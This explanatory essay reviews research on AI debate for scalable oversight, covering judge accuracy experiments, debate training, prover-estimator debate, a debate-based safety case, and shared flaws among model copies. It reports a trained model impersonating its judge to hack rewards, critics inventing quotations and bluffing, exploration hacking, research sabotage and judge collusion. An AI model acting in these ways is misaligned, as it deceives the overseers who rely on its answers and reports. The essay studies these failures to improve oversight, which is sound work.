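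*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested written debates between people. Nineteen participants, many of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a difficult question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

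The judges' mistakes suggest that better debaters would help. In 46% of their errors in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of their errors in consultancies, the adviser had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled adviser might obscure it even better. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate and consultancy did equally well.

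Later work with language models found the expected trend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the text, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Stronger single advisers, by contrast, can make judges less accurate. In experiments described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), this happened because judges agreed with them more.

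Part of the contrast may come from gullible judges. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on these experiments, mentions an AI judge that believed the adviser about 90% of the time. If half the advisers are wrong and such a judge believes right and wrong ones equally often, its accuracy is 50%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a better-calibrated judge and found that its accuracy still rose as the debaters became more skilled (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

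Assigning the adviser a wrong answer half the time favours debate, because a judge who always trusts that adviser is right only half the time. If the adviser chose its own answers and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes this condition in its summary of debate's advantage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, and found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser's side was random. According to Qian's summary, debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could see an article hidden from the judge, but results were mixed when everyone saw the same material. Further rounds brought no significant benefit.

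Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from giving judges information they lacked, which also helps peer groups whose members have different information. That success is weaker evidence that a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

### Judges who see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that ability on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model proposed a solution, and a copy acting as critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which saw the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The main baseline was a single adviser that defended its own solution but did not have to defend a wrong one. The last column gives debate's advantage in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal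 weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
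| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first three pairs worked on programs and the last two on puzzles. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's advantage was 7.3 points. A large gap in problem-solving ability did not guarantee a gain, as the second row shows. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs without a gain, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs.

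Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique. The critic was free to agree and had no reward for winning, so it acted more like a separate checker than an opponent. The results are therefore encouraging for critique, but they don't show what would happen if the critic wanted to deceive the judge. Since the critic was the better classifier in the successful pairs, someone who trusted it could have used its verdict directly.

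Carro and colleagues again assigned the debaters their sides. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true and false statements about ten technologies unfamiliar to most people, such as "mirror life", in three turns of up to 100 words each. People made 507 decisions across five experiments. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards, so the baseline was the judge's own unaided answer. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

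Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028), but fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. With two options, the debate judges would also have improved, to about 50%, if they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin. The consultancy judges started near 50%, so tossing a coin would not have helped them. The debate percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and 92 coin tosses would give 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time. Debate did help people who began below chance, but this is modest evidence that it led them to the truth.

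Language models benefited less consistently. As a judge, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

The study also tested voting and discussion among panels of three to seven judges. A weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. No panel procedure significantly improved the language models' group accuracy. When similar models deliberated, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

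In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together instead of competing. Two strong models that disagreed on an expert-level question looked for the exact point in dispute and could adopt each other's answer before a weak judge decided. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. The formal setup covers disagreements in which one of the two models is right. If the test questions fit that setup, picking an answer at random would score 50%, so standard debate apparently didn't help these judges.

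The collaborative version is close to a peer discussion with a judge at the end. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models honestly seek the truth and that the judge nearly always accepts what they agree on. The judge would therefore nearly always accept a wrong answer if both models agreed on it.

### Training a model against its judge

All these experiments used debate to help a judge decide, but debate is meant to supply rewards for training. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) came closer to this use by evolving prompts that made debaters win more often. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, which the paper calls relatively weak evidence that optimal debate leads to the truth.

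In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) rewards a model according to another model's judgement of its answers, so the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In the debate version, the model also acted as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. A third version based rewards on the answer key, to show what accurate supervision could achieve.

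| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More importantly, training with a critic kept accuracy close to its peak. This stability is valuable because in real use there would be no answer key to show when to stop training. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while rewards kept rising, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

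The critic did not become honest, though. It learned to point out real gaps but also to quibble about wording, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and bluffed. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and they describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose while the critic increasingly fooled the judge.

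### The missing comparison with a vote

None of the main comparisons above tests debate against a vote among the stronger model's own independent answers. Most use a single adviser or the judge alone, and Jiang and colleagues use another form of debate. The omission matters because, if a strong model answers honestly, a judge could accept its most common answer without understanding any argument. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone and its judge 12.5%. In the training experiment, the model could have been rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own separate solutions. This would have required no judge, so the model would have had none to exploit. The published figures don't show whether this method would have reached 74.7%.

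A vote is a fair alternative to debate only when the model's samples are honest attempts. In the study by Michael and colleagues, everyone who had unlimited time with the story answered the questions correctly, so a vote among honest readers would have been nearly perfect, but the study was about readers with a reason to mislead. If a model has learned to give a false answer, most of its samples will give that answer, and counting them makes it look better supported. Debate at least rewards a copy of the model for exposing the false answer.

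A decisive test would therefore compare debate, a single adviser and a vote, using a model that tends to mislead. Kenton and colleagues came closest when they prompted their model to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction with or without a critic, and the judge was again more reliable with debate. They call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a learned tendency.

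### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A debater that wants to expose a false argument may be unable to find the error. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters know that the argument is false, but neither knows which range contains a factor. An opponent who has to pick a range to challenge will probably pick one without a factor and lose. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which had already appeared in experiments with human debaters.

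*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's role. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover has the direction right, it gains the size of the error, and if not, it loses the same amount. The debaters repeat this process on the chosen subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the estimate.

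Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says its probability is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the one where it is false, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can also reject the overall conclusion, because it knows one of the ten is false, so the prover can no longer win by hiding a flaw.

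Under the same rule, a correct argument can lose if a few small doubts are enough to overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for a fixed number ρ. Suppose a conclusion requires most studies of a drug to be positive, and two thirds are. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10.

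Their theorem has two halves:

- An honest prover that knows the answers to its subclaims and has a stable argument earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument.
- Against any prover, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can hold the average payoff to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

The prover therefore does best by being right. If it has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a true claim, which is safe but not useful. The paper's original definition of stability led to an error in the theorem, which a later version corrected.

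The guarantees may be hard to use in training. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256, out of a maximum of 1. The estimator's extra computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. This factor is an upper bound from the proof, and a trained model might need far less computation, but the theorem does not show that it would.

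### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a safety case that relied on debate would need. All four researchers list the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as an affiliation. Their imagined system does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back a report, and starts afresh.

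The developer would have to establish four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. That share does not grow in use, because debates and retraining continue.
4. The remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Each claim has gaps. The first could fail because a model might deliberately avoid trying winning strategies, such as a counterargument it wants to hide from people, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and they rely on prover-estimator debate for this. It also requires human judges without large systematic errors, because random mistakes should average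 out during training but a bias that debaters can exploit will not. Models would simulate most of the human judgements to save time, and those models might collude with the debaters.

The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. If a system takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% are wrong, the developer must assume that the system chose those ten wrong actions to do the most damage together. That may be tolerable for research in a sealed data centre, but not where one action can cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind.

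### Copies with a common flaw

Debaters usually have the same weights, so they share most of their blind spots. Suppose a flaw makes every copy of a model give the same wrong answer to 8% of two-option questions. On the rest, each copy is right 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Copies | Chance that all agree | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 17.2% |
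| 3 | 75.2% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 20.0% |

When ten copies agree unanimously, they are wrong more often than a single copy is. The copies always agree on the flawed questions, but random errors sometimes keep them from agreeing on the sound ones, so adding copies increases the share of unanimous answers that come from flawed questions. Majority voting still becomes more accurate with more copies, but its accuracy cannot exceed 92%.

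If two such copies debate and choose their own answers, they will agree on every question affected by their shared flaw, and the judge will hear no objection. Assigning sides has an advantage here, because one copy has to argue for the answer neither would have chosen. But that copy may not know any good reason for the answer, while its opponent can give the reasons that mislead them both. A judge from the same family of models may find those reasons convincing too. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data.

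When the copies share a flaw, the effect of rewarding a critic depends on whether the flaw lies in what they know or in what they aim for. A reward cannot make a critic report a mistake it is unable to recognise. If the copies recognise the mistake but prefer to hide it, the reward might change their behaviour, unless they avoid exploring the arguments that would expose it. In either case the judge sees two copies in agreement and cannot tell from this which explanation is true, or whether anything is wrong.
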